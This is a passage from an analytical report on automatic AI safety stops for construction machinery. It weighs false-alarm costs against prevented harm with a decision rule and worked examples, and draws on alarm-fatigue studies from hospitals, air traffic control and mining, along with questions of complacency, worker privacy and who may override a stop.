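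|---|---|---|---|
| One movement | Reverse travel blocked, other controls working | Whether the machine is on a slope or crossing a road or railway | Slow down and let the operator move clear |
| One machine | Load on the ground, brakes set | Whether it is holding a load, and whether anything else depends on its power | Block movement towards people and alert the operator |
| One task | Trench supported and fenced, or concrete poured to a planned joint | Which steps the crew has finished | Start nothing new and continue to the next safe stopping point |
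| Whole site | Every task in its own safe state | The stage of every task, and who must stay to finish it safely | Clear everyone else out while each crew stops in sequence |

As with an interlock, engineers would have to define the safe states in advance, because the software cannot reliably infer them from a picture. They would also have to specify what happens when the system cannot identify the current stage of the work. Stopping is a sensible default for a vehicle reversing on level ground. For a suspended load or a concrete pour, the system should alert the person in charge by default, and stop the work only if someone is in such immediate danger that any stop would be better than none.

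Even a very broad stop order can leave room to finish safely. When the Federal Aviation Administration immediately grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, as Perez notes. One exception was enough because every aircraft would be safe once it had landed. On a building site, one crew might need to lower a load while another finishes bracing a wall, and if the work is running late, the schedule will not show how far either crew has got. An AI system without a current record of each task could still recommend closing the site, but each supervisor would have to work out how to stop safely.

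## How many false stops is one prevented accident worth?

Even a stop that puts nobody in danger costs the contractor money, because the operator waits, lorries queue and a load of concrete may go to waste. If the excavator camera halts the machine because of a shadow, the contractor gets nothing in return. Whether the camera should be able to stop the machine, or the whole site, therefore depends on how often its alarms are correct and how much each stop costs.

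### The decision rule

The trade-off fits in one line:

stop when p × e × H > C + R

- p is the chance that the danger is real, given what the system has detected.
- H is the expected harm if the danger is real and work continues. It is an average, because many dangerous situations end without an accident.
- e is the share of that harm that a stop would prevent.
- C is the cost of stopping, including lost work, wages and the restart.
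- R is the expected harm that the stop itself may cause, such as a dropped load.

If work continues, the expected harm is p × H. If it stops, the contractor bears C + R, plus the expected harm that the stop comes too late to prevent, p × (1 − e) × H. Stopping is better on average when p × e × H is greater than C + R, which means p, the chance of danger, is above the threshold of (C + R) / (e × H).

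Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whom to treat. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives one patient in 100 a serious side effect. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug makes sense only for patients whose heart attack risk is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%, the same as the risk of the side effect. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%.

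A stop can also come too late. *A Framework for Evaluating Earthquake Early Warning for an Infrastructure Network* (2021) models automatic stops on the San Francisco Bay Area's commuter railway. Trains would get 8.4 seconds of warning on average before the shaking, but a train at 50 mph needs about 17 seconds to stop. For an excavator reversing towards someone two metres away, e may likewise be well below 1.

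### A worked example

On a hypothetical site, people and machines come close to each other 50,000 times a month, and ten of those encounters are dangerous. A camera system with 95% sensitivity would stop the machine in 9.5 of the ten on average. If the system also has 99% specificity, it would wrongly stop the machine in 1% of the safe encounters, or about 500 a month. Only 9.5 of its roughly 509 monthly stops, or 1.9%, would be correct.

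The cause is the low base rate, the share of all encounters that are dangerous, which here is one in 5,000. Even a small error rate among the 49,990 safe encounters produces far more stops than the ten dangerous ones can. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about warnings for drivers. Detecting all ten dangerous encounters would raise the share of correct stops to only 2.0%.

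Suppose each dangerous encounter has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $10 million, so H is $100,000. For simplicity, suppose also that a stop prevents all of this harm and causes none, so e is 1 and R is 0. If halting one machine for a few minutes costs $200, the threshold is 0.2%. If halting the whole site costs $20,000, the threshold is 20%. The camera is well above the first threshold and far below the second, so it should be allowed to stop the machine but not the site.

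The last two columns of the table show the monthly balance, meaning the harm prevented minus the cost of all the stops.

| Specificity | False stops a month | Share of stops that are right | Balance if each stop halts one machine | Balance if each stop halts the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 1.9% | +$848,000 | −$9.2 million |
| 99.9% | 50 | 16% | +$938,000 | −$240,000 |
| 99.99% | 5 | 66% | +$947,000 | +$660,000 |

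Since only one dangerous encounter in 100 ends in an accident, preventing one accident takes about 100 correct stops. Avoiding a $10 million loss would cover the cost of 50,000 machine stops, so the contractor could accept up to 49,900 false ones for each accident prevented. It would cover only 500 site stops, of which 400 could be false. With 99% specificity, the camera would make about 5,300 false stops for each accident prevented, which is well within the limit for machine stops but far above the limit for site stops.

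Vickers and colleagues use the term "exchange rate" for the number of false alarms worth one correct alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains, for cancer tests, that a 20% threshold implies a rate of four to one. By the same arithmetic, a 0.2% threshold implies 499 to one. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) suggests that a designer might count an unnoticed collision as ten times worse than a false alarm, which would justify an alarm whenever the chance of a collision exceeds one in 11.

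### How many false stops a detector can afford

The rule also gives the highest false-alarm rate at which a stopping system is better than none. This rate is the odds of danger (10 to 49,990) multiplied by the detector's sensitivity and by the exchange rate. The camera could wrongly stop the machine in up to 9.5% of safe encounters, but the whole site in only 0.08%, or 38 a month. The contractor can write the maximum rate into the purchase contract. The vision-language model that wrongly flagged 62 of Zhou's 70 safe photographs would exceed even the limit for stopping a single machine.

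A contractor who meets the limit should still check whether each change in the settings is worth its cost. Suppose a more cautious setting raises the camera's sensitivity to 99% but lowers its specificity to 95%. About 0.4% of all its stops would be correct, still above the 0.2% threshold. But the change would add 2,000 stops a month, costing $400,000, to catch 0.4 more dangerous encounters, worth $40,000. The extra stops would cost ten times what they save, although the system as a whole would still save more than it costs.

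The best setting also varies between users with the same sensors. In the railway model, trains stop when the forecast shaking anywhere on the network exceeds a third of the level that might damage the track. They would stop about once a year, and 78% of the stops would be unnecessary. The model's estimate is that stopping on a forecast below the damage level is better than waiting for trackside sensors to measure damaging shaking only if the expected loss from a mile of damaged track is roughly 800 times the cost of a stop. *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy* (2019) likewise concludes that users who can tolerate false alerts do best with a low threshold, because it misses fewer earthquakes.

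A high detection score is not enough to decide this either. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms that move objects on instruction. They saved each attempt at many points, then replayed it from those points with different responses. Of 66 failed attempts in one group, 14 contained a point from which the robot had a fair chance of succeeding if it carried on. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery. In other conditions, the script made success less likely.

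When the only response was to stop and start again, even a perfect detector could interrupt only 2.0 to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded before the restarts took more time than it saved by ending doomed attempts early. One monitor, tuned to interrupt 5% of good attempts, did worse than no monitor. Nobody was in danger in these tests, so a stop could save only time. A system that prevents injuries can be worth using with many more false alarms, but its buyer still has to compare it with having no system.

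### The official value of a life

Governments already put money values on preventing deaths when they assess safety rules. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. The US Coast Guard explains that a value of $13.2 million corresponds to paying $132 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death, and is not the price of any particular person's life. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

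Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses a much lower figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a death at work at £2,264,000, or about $3 million. If the contractor used this value for the accident in the example, H would fall to $30,000 and the threshold for a site stop would rise to 67%. Even a camera with 99.99% specificity would then fall just short. The threshold for a machine stop would rise only to 0.7%, which the original camera would still clear.

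These values are also open to political dispute. In February, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its two-year-old guidance on them, citing weak evidence and the appearance of inflating benefits to support regulation.

### What a wide stop costs

South African mining gives an idea of what wide stops cost. Under Section 54 of the mine safety law, an inspector can halt all or part of a mine. Miningmx's *Section 54s cost SA mines R4.8bn in 2015* (2016) reports an estimate by the Chamber of Mines, the industry association, that these stops cost 4.84 billion rand in lost revenue in 2015. The average stop lasted about five days and cost about 13 million rand, or roughly $1 million, excluding idle miners' wages and restart costs.

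The Chamber had an interest in a high figure, and lost revenue overstates the loss. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a company that only postpones production should count the interest and extra operating costs, not the full value of the output. Ore stays in the ground during a stop, much like the oil in the checklist's example. But a mine with thin margins may have to close because of the delay. Some South African mines work 22 or 23 shifts a month and break even only after the 19th or 20th, so a five-day stop makes them lose money that month.

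Taken at face value, the 2015 losses come to about $360 million. To offset them, the stops would have had to prevent about 25 deaths that year at the American value of a life, or about 120 at the British value. In 2015, 77 miners died. The National Union of Mineworkers credits the stops with a rapid fall in deaths, according to Engineering News' *NUM lambastes Sibanye's legal bid against DMR over Section 54 stoppages*, but deaths can fall for many reasons, so the totals aren't enough to work out how many lives the stops saved.

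Much of the dispute concerns scope. In October 2016 an inspector found faults on level 44 of AngloGold Ashanti's Kopanang mine, a very small part of the operation, and banned explosives and underground haulage throughout the mine. The ban closed the mine at a cost of about 9.5 million rand a day, according to *Using a Sledgehammer to Crack a Nut* (2018), a legal commentary on the case. The Labour Court suspended the order everywhere except level 44 because nothing found there suggested that the other levels were unsafe.

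The decision rule gives the same answer. Extending the stop to the other levels raised C greatly and, on the evidence before the court, prevented no further harm. A wider stop could have made sense if the faults on level 44 had indicated danger elsewhere, for instance because the same crew had stored explosives on every level. The mines ministry has defended blanket stoppages as necessary to save lives, CNBC Africa reported. *Managing health and safety enforcement in South African mining* (Colyn, Foster and Nolan, 2026) still advises companies on how to respond to disproportionate notices.

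The same requirement should apply when an AI system widens a stop. The employer should be able to identify the evidence of danger for each additional machine, task or area the system halts.

### When the inputs are wrong

A contractor will not know most of these numbers precisely. HSE warns that some inputs to such calculations may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and recommends varying them to see whether the conclusion changes. The table does this for the original camera, with 99% specificity.

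| Change to the example | Share of stops that are right | Threshold for a machine stop | Threshold for a site stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 0.2% | 20% |
| Harm three times higher | 1.9% | 0.07% | 7% |
| Harm three times lower | 1.9% | 0.6% | 60% |
| One dangerous encounter a month, not ten | 0.19% | 0.2% | 20% |
| One stop in 1,000 causes a $10 million accident | 1.9% | 10% | 30% |
| Harm and dangerous encounters three times lower, costs three times higher | 0.6% | 1.8% | Never worthwhile |

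The camera should not stop the site in any of these cases. A machine stop is still justified if the estimate of harm is wrong by a factor of three, but not under any of the last three changes. The most worrying change is the small chance that the stop itself causes an accident, because it raises the threshold for a machine stop fiftyfold. It is therefore more important for a contractor to be sure that stopping is safe than to know exactly what a delay costs.

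The base rate is probably the hardest input to estimate, since few sites count close encounters that end harmlessly. It also varies between sites, so a supplier's figure from one may be wrong for another. The contractor could run the camera for a month without connecting it to the drive and have experienced people review the recordings. The share of alarms they judge correct would give a direct estimate of p. They would also need to review a sample of footage without alarms to find hazards the camera missed.

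### Who pays and who is at risk

The rule adds up costs and harms without regard to who bears them. By HSE's figures, a workplace death costs British society £2,264,000, of which the victim and their family bear about £2,012,000, the government about £141,000 and the employer only £111,200, or 5%.

If the contractor in the example counted only its own 5% share of the harm but the whole cost of the stops, its threshold for a machine stop would rise from 0.2% to about 4%, more than twice the camera's 1.9%. It would then save money by disconnecting a camera that prevents about nine times as much harm as it costs. Concern for its reputation might change its decision, but a contractor that considered only its direct costs would choose too few stops.

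The worker on foot has the opposite incentive, because they face nearly all of the danger and, if paid by the hour, lose little when the excavator stops. A subcontractor can lose paid hours without choosing the settings, as happened at the Korean shipyards before Samsung Heavy Industries promised compensation. Employers should therefore count the harm to everyone when they set the threshold, and let the people who face that harm see and challenge the numbers.

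### The duty to protect

Many people would object to the calculation itself. According to an article from ETUI-REHS, a European trade-union research institute, even asking whether an employer may leave a risk in place because prevention costs too much assumes that a human life has a price. European law offers some support for this objection, since the 1989 directive on safety at work states that its measures "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations" (Eurofound, 2007). In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc v. Donovan* (1981), a case about exposure to cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had placed workers' health above every consideration except whether protection was achievable, so OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits when it set that kind of standard.

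A worked example from HSE shows why the arithmetic can seem offensive. An explosion at a chemical plant could kill 20 people and permanently injure 40, but has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at 2003 values.

But a duty to protect cannot mean stopping whenever there is any chance of danger, because the site would halt at every one of its 50,000 encounters. According to Eurofound, the European Court of Justice found that employers need not ensure a workplace with zero risk. Any working detector has a threshold for stopping work, and that threshold implies a dollar value for the harm even if nobody writes it down. If a stop costs $20,000 and a contractor stops the site only when the chance of danger reaches 50%, the contractor is treating a dangerous encounter as a $40,000 harm.

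British law gives safety more weight than cost but doesn't require every precaution. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it takes is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it averts. HSE has no fixed formula, but its rules of thumb allow costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers and ten times for high risks to the public. A factor of three would lower the threshold for a site stop from 20% to about 7%, which a camera with 99.9% specificity would meet. A factor of ten would lower it to 2%, still just above the original camera's 1.9%. The factor should apply only to the cost of delay, since any harm the stop may cause is also a risk to people.

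HSE also bars employers from using such calculations to escape a legal duty or to avoid established good practice. If the law requires a barrier between the excavator and the workers on foot, an employer cannot leave it out, even if the calculation comes out in favour of the camera.

The objection is strongest when the danger is certain. If halting the site cost $150,000, more than the $100,000 of expected harm, the rule would let work continue even with a person certainly in danger. That person would face a 1% chance of death, a thousand times the risk in the Coast Guard's example, and people would probably demand far more than a thousand times $132 to accept it. The person also hasn't agreed to the risk, and the savings go to somebody else. The rule is reasonable for uncertain alarms, but once someone confirms a serious danger, the duty to protect people should outweigh the cost of delay,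 however large.

### Checking before a wide stop

For hazards that develop slowly, the contractor can often have someone check an alarm cheaply before stopping work. Suppose each check costs $100 and the site is halted only when the danger is real. In the example, 509 checks would cost about $51,000 a month and the 9.5 site stops $190,000, for a total of $241,000. Stopping the site for every alarm would cost more than $10 million. With the checks, the stops would still prevent $950,000 of harm, or $475,000 if half of the harm occurred while the alarms were being checked.

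A crack spreading slowly along a trench wall may leave time for such a check. There is no time when a person is behind a reversing excavator, but the camera then needs to trigger only the $200 stop, which is already justified. The saving on site stops also depends on the person checking alarms judging the five-hundredth as carefully as the first, even though about 98% of them are false.

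## What do repeated false alarms do to the people who must respond?

In the worked example, the camera system on the building site raises about 509 alarms a month, fewer than ten of them real. If every alarm cuts a machine's drive, the system works whether or not anyone believes it, but if the alarm only sounds a buzzer in the cab or sends a supervisor to look, its value depends on how people respond after hundreds of false alarms. Much of the evidence on this comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range.

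### One month in intensive care

In 2010 the American press reported the death of a patient whose monitor had sounded several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal officials concluded that alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response after many alarms that needed no action, contributed to the death.

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded the alarms in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible. The researchers put the audible alarms at 187 per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

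Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the abnormal heart rhythm alarms against other recordings from the same patients and judged 88.8% false. A patient brushing their teeth could set off an alarm meant for cardiac arrest. Even among 168 alarms that correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

Part of the burden came from how staff and manufacturers had set up the monitors. Some alarm limits did not suit the patient, and some monitors kept sounding alarms for an irregular rhythm the patient always had. The software also misread heartbeats that looked faint on some electrodes but clear on others. A site camera would cause similar trouble if it raised alarms all day at a storage yard where people always walk past parked machines.

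### Alarms that are right and still useless

Better detection would remove only some of these alarms. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for 210 hours. Reviewers judged whether each alarm correctly reflected the patient's condition and whether it called for action, such as giving treatment or consulting a colleague.

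| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms about a patient's condition | 1,014 | 1,431 |
| Correct reading | 75.6% | 38.9% |
| Needed action | 12.9% | 1.0% |

If every incorrect reading had been removed, 17% of the remaining alarms in intensive care and fewer than 3% on the ward would have needed action. Heart rate alarms in intensive care were correct 95.4% of the time, but only 1% of them needed a response. The researchers favoured patients with many alarms when selecting whom to study, so these shares may not hold for a typical patient.

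On a building site, the equivalent is the signaller, whose job is to stand near the excavator and guide the operator. A camera that raises an alarm every time it detects the signaller is accurate, but those alarms are useless. To avoid them, the system would need information about who is supposed to be there and whether the operator has seen them. A contractor who asks a supplier only for the camera's detection rate will not learn how often its alarms will signal real danger.

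### Slower responses

Bonafide and colleagues also examined whether useless alarms delayed the response to later ones. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room after an alarm that could have signalled an emergency, and counted how many of that patient's alarms in the preceding two hours had needed no action. They included only alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room.

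| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

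In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after 80 needless alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. If the ward pattern held on a hazardous site, a supervisor's average response time could look acceptable even though a few alarms went unanswered for an hour.

Alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation for the slower responses. The study was too small to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill each child was, and a nurse with a difficult patient may respond slowly because there is more to do. The groups with the most alarms included only 27 responses in intensive care and 58 on the ward. The same research group later filmed 551 hours of care and 11,745 alarms. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), response times in the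 group's later research varied with how long the nurse had been working, the number of patients per nurse, how ill the child was, and physical and mental fatigue.

Nurses also choose which alarms to answer. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, monitored the rooms of ten premature babies in a Dutch hospital for almost 2,400 hours. When a critical alarm sounded and no nurse was in the room, one came within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. Yet most of the 56 nurses who answered a questionnaire thought these alarms were relevant. They said they first looked at their handheld device and considered what they knew about the baby.

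Nurses were more likely to respond to alarms for a slow heartbeat than for low blood oxygen, and to alarms that lasted longer. They also responded faster to babies whose condition was unstable. Half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within ten seconds, and a nurse who waited a moment often found the problem gone, so some apparent neglect was probably good judgement.

People need information to judge whether an alarm is real. In Philadelphia, the text message sent to a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor". More than half of the Dutch nurses wanted to see the patient's heart and oxygen traces on their handheld devices. A buzzer in an excavator's cab is as uninformative as the Philadelphia message. A screen showing the person and their distance from the machine would let the operator quickly dismiss a false alarm and take a real one seriously.

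Some hospital alarms could also be delayed. In a newborn unit in Kenya, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A short delay would silence many of them, but a premature baby cannot go long without oxygen. Site software could likewise take time to confirm a slow hazard, such as a crack in a trench wall, but it could not wait when a person is behind a reversing excavator. The most urgent site alarms are therefore the hardest to filter.

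### Answering as often as the alarm is right

Bonafide and colleagues note that people in psychology experiments quickly learn to ignore alarms, or answer them more slowly, when many are false. In one pattern, called probability matching, people answer about the same share of alarms as they expect to be real, so if they expect one alarm in ten to be real, they answer about one in ten.

This is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell real alarms from false ones. Keep p and H from the decision rule for stopping work, and let a be the cost of answering an alarm and q the share of alarms that the person answers. The average cost of each alarm is:

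q × a + (1 − q) × p × H

The loss is linear in q, so an extreme value of q is always best. The person should answer every alarm if p × H is greater than a, and none if it is smaller.

In the site example, p is 1.9% and H is $100,000, so ignoring an alarm costs about $1,900 on average. If glancing at a screen costs the operator $5 of time, the operator should answer all 509 alarms. Assuming that an answered alarm works as well as an automatic stop, this would prevent $950,000 of harm a month for about $2,500. An operator who matched probabilities would answer 1.9% of the alarms and prevent about $18,000 of harm. The camera would then lose 98% of its value, with no change in its accuracy, because it relied on someone to respond.

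The operator's experience would encourage ignoring alarms. Only one dangerous encounter in 100 ends in an accident, so about one ignored alarm in 5,400 would lead to an accident. An operator who ignored ten a day could work for two years without seeing a consequence. Pilots who land safely from unstable approaches can also wrongly conclude that the practice is safe.

### Trust in the alarm and trust in the silence

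People seldom ignore alarms at random, because they can often check whether an alarm is true. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how people respond when they can check. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for system failures. The students had to do some mental arithmetic to tell whether the gauge was out of range. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. Three of the four groups had an automatic aid that announced failures, and two of these aids were right only 60% of the time.

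The table shows how well each group distinguished failures from normal readings. A higher score is better.

| Automatic aid | Failures announced, out of 40 | False alarms in 40 normal trials | Detection score (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Always right | 40 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 |

The aid prone to false alarms flagged every failure, yet its users were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. They reported a failure after 93% of the correct alerts, but also after 35% of the false ones. Overall, they accepted about two-thirds of the alerts, when 56% were correct. That is fairly close to probability matching, which would mean accepting 56%, but the students could use the gauge in front of them to judge which alerts to accept.

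Dixon and colleagues tested a theory that separates two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on with other work when it does not. The theory predicts that false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance, but in their experiment false alarms reduced both. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely trust its silence. Yet even in trials when it stayed silent, they tracked the target worse than users of the perfect aid, apparently because they kept checking the gauge.

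On a site, some of that extra checking would be welcome, since an excavator operator who doubts the camera may look behind the machine more often. But that takes attention away from something else, such as the trench in front or the load on the hook. The experiment also differed from real work in important ways. The students faced no danger, knew in advance which kind of mistake their aid would make, and saw a failure in half of the trials, whereas in the site example one encounter in 5,000 is dangerous.

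Evidence from air traffic control suggests that false alarms don't always make people stop responding. Conflict alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close. In radar records of 497 alerts at five control facilities, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true one or respond late. Controllers watch the traffic throughout their shifts, so they may already know about a conflict when the alert sounds, or be able to check it at a glance.

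Those controllers' alerts were also right more than half the time. In one part of West African airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). That is less than one alert a day, which is too few to overwhelm anyone. But because only two were real, a controller could reasonably come to expect the next one to be false. Reducing the number of alarms does not restore trust unless the remaining ones are right more often.

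### More alarms than one person can check

Even a conscientious supervisor may not have time to check every alarm properly. Suppose a supervisor works 22 ten-hour days a month and needs three minutes per alarm. With 99% specificity, the camera system raises about 23 alarms a day, which take a little over an hour to check. At the more cautious setting described earlier, with 95% specificity, it raises about 114 a day, which take nearly six hours. The supervisor would have to rush the checks, skip some, or spend more than half the day on them.

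The alarms would also come in bursts, because people and machines come close together most often when several crews are working at once, which is when the supervisor has least time to check. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a similar problem on a submarine, where one sailor would watch for cyberattacks while also helping to track nearby ships. The alert list might show an intruder's hidden software beside a notice about an outdated printer. The crew could not fix the cause of some alerts at sea, and others would never clear because they come from the system as installed. Research on memory suggests that people can hold about four items in mind at once, and that beyond that limit their thinking breaks down rather than just slowing.

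Conklin and colleagues propose a system that estimates how busy the crew is from data the vessel already collects, then holds back minor alerts at busy times. It would record everything it hid for later review. The idea is untested, but a building site could try a simple version. While a crane is lifting, the system could hold back messages about missing helmets but still warn of a person under the load.

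Ranking alarms by importance has some experimental support. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) asked 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant in one of four groups. The first group had an ordinary alarm system, the second had alarms ranked by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had an AI assistant as well. Each group faced two fairly simple faults and one that set off a flood of alarms. In the flood, participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time a colleague outside was expected to need to repair the cooling system.

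Ranking the alarms made little difference during simple faults. During the alarm flood, participants with ranked alarms made fewer errors than those without, although the plant set off about the same number of alarms for both groups. The evidence is modest, since the researchers made 31 comparisons between the groups and chance alone could produce one or two apparent differences.

The AI assistant had nearly the opposite pattern. It detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and listed the steps to take. Participants who used it reacted to and recovered from simple faults faster than those with only ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. In the flood, it did not clearly reduce errors or improve outcomes. Employers should therefore be wary of judging an AI adviser by its performance on quiet days, because the people who need it most will be dealing with many problems at once.

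### When the alarm stops the machine

A stop removes most of this dependence on attention, but false stops still irritate operators. If the 500 false stops a month fall evenly on five machines, each machine's drive cuts out for no reason between four and five times a day. A stop for a real danger comes about once every 12 working days.

Drew and colleagues report that hospital clinicians sometimes silence alarms at the central station without checking the patient, or permanently disable those they find bothersome, and that American authorities have warned of deaths as a result. Getting a camera disconnected on a hazardous site does more harm than ignoring a single buzzer, because it prevents every later stop.

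Even so, the stop could remain useful if crews often disconnected the camera. If they did so for half of all working hours, the stop would still prevent about $475,000 of harm a month, compared with $18,000 for a buzzer whose users match probabilities. The stop would do worse than that buzzer only if the camera were disconnected about 98% of the time. This assumes that crews disconnect it at random. They are more likely to do so when false stops are most frequent, perhaps at dusk or in a crowded corner of the site, and those may also be the most dangerous conditions.

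A provisional stop can also bring alarm fatigue back, because an operator who can restart the machine by pressing a button is still responding to an alarm. With some 50 false stops for every real one, the operator may start pressing the button without looking. The mining machines described earlier avoid this because they stay still until the miner's device has left the stop zone. If a camera cannot confirm that the area is clear, the screen could at least show the operator what caused the stop before the button becomes active.

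The same mining systems may make warnings more credible by following the lights and beeps with a stop. If a miner ignores the warning, the machine soon stops, even if nobody was about to be hurt. People probably learn to ignore a buzzer sooner when no stop follows it.

### Watching less carefully

A reliable system carries a different risk, which researchers call complacency. People who trust the system may stop checking what it does. Conklin and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that the effect is stronger when people are doing several tasks at once and when the machine's reliability stays constant. *AI won't take your job—but it might take your safety skills*, an opinion article in The Safety Mag, argues without data that workers who follow prompts all day may lose the habit of checking conditions for themselves. It adds that few organisations would notice, because they count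 incidents and response times but seldom test whether people can work safely without the system.

In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the students whose aid missed most failures stayed alert and caught 95% of the failures it missed, although their tracking suffered. But they knew the aid was unreliable, and it failed 32 times in 80 trials. The site camera misses one dangerous encounter every two months. On a site with 50 workers, each worker would experience a miss about once every eight years, nearly always without injury. Workers could not learn from experience how much to trust the camera, so the contractor would have to tell them when and where it fails.

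The more dangerous encounters the system stops, the more complacency it can offset. If it stops a share s of these encounters, and complacency multiplies them by k, the safety benefit disappears once k reaches 1 / (1 − s).

| Share of dangerous encounters the camera stops | Increase in dangerous encounters that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 95% | 20 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 50% | 2 times |

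If a camera stops 95% of dangerous encounters, workers would have to get into 20 times as many to cancel out its benefit. If it misses one in five at dusk, five times as many would be enough at that hour. The greatest risk may come from partial coverage. If only half of the machines have the 95% camera, it stops 47.5% of dangerous encounters on the site, and the benefit disappears if such encounters nearly double. A worker who has learned to step behind one excavator without looking may do the same behind a hired machine that has no camera.

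A contractor could check for this by counting how often people come dangerously close to machines. The month-long trial suggested earlier to measure false alarms, with the camera running but not yet connected to the drive, would give a count to compare against. If the count rises after the camera starts stopping machines, workers are probably relying on it too much. The contractor could then fit the system to every machine, clearly mark the machines without it, or separate people and machines with barriers, which don't depend on anyone staying alert.

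Conklin and colleagues suggest making people regularly review a sample of the system's decisions, partly to keep their judgement in practice. On a site, a supervisor could review a few recordings each week without first seeing whether the camera had raised an alarm. This would also reveal some of the hazards the camera missed.

### Who sees the recordings

All of these checks require recording people at work, and how workers react may depend on what else managers do with the recordings. Hospital staff have readily accepted cameras in research projects. In *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017), all 38 nurses caring for the children in the study agreed to be filmed. Only one said that filming had affected her work, because parents wanted privacy while she changed their baby. None of the Dutch nurses declined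 to take part either.

However, the conditions in Philadelphia were reassuring. The researchers asked each nurse and a parent for consent, and removed the cameras after about six hours. Bonafide and colleagues had also obtained a federal certificate of confidentiality to protect the people in their earlier study. A construction worker filmed all day by an employer has less reason to be relaxed. ConstructAI, the Chinese system described earlier, follows up each violation in a way that is useful for fixing a missing guardrail but could make the worker in the picture feel accused.

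False alarms make this worse. If every alarm from the example camera led to a note in a worker's file, managers would write about 500 mistaken notes a month and fewer than ten deserved ones. Workers would have good reason to want the camera removed, even though it protects them.

The contractor needs the recordings to find out how often the camera is wrong and whether people are becoming careless, but neither measurement requires names or faces. The software could blur faces before anyone reviews the footage, and the contractor and workers could agree in advance on the few cases, such as a serious injury, in which someone may see the original.

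## Who should be able to override the system or restart the work?

An excavator operator whose drive cuts out for no reason four or five times a day will want a quick way to get moving again. A button in the cab could provide one, but it could do several different things, some much more dangerous than others.

### Four powers

Adding a stop means halting work that the system would have let continue. Cancelling a stop ends a halt that the system has called, and restarting sets the machine moving again after that. Switching off or bypassing the system prevents it from stopping the machine until somebody turns it back on.

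A contractor can give the power to override the system and the power to restart work to different people. Everyone on the site should be able to stop work when the system hasn't, because the camera will miss some hazards. *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm Morgan Lewis, says supervisors should keep ultimate authority to stop work whatever an AI system indicates. It gives a crane working in a warehouse as an example of an unusual condition that a system may fail to flag.

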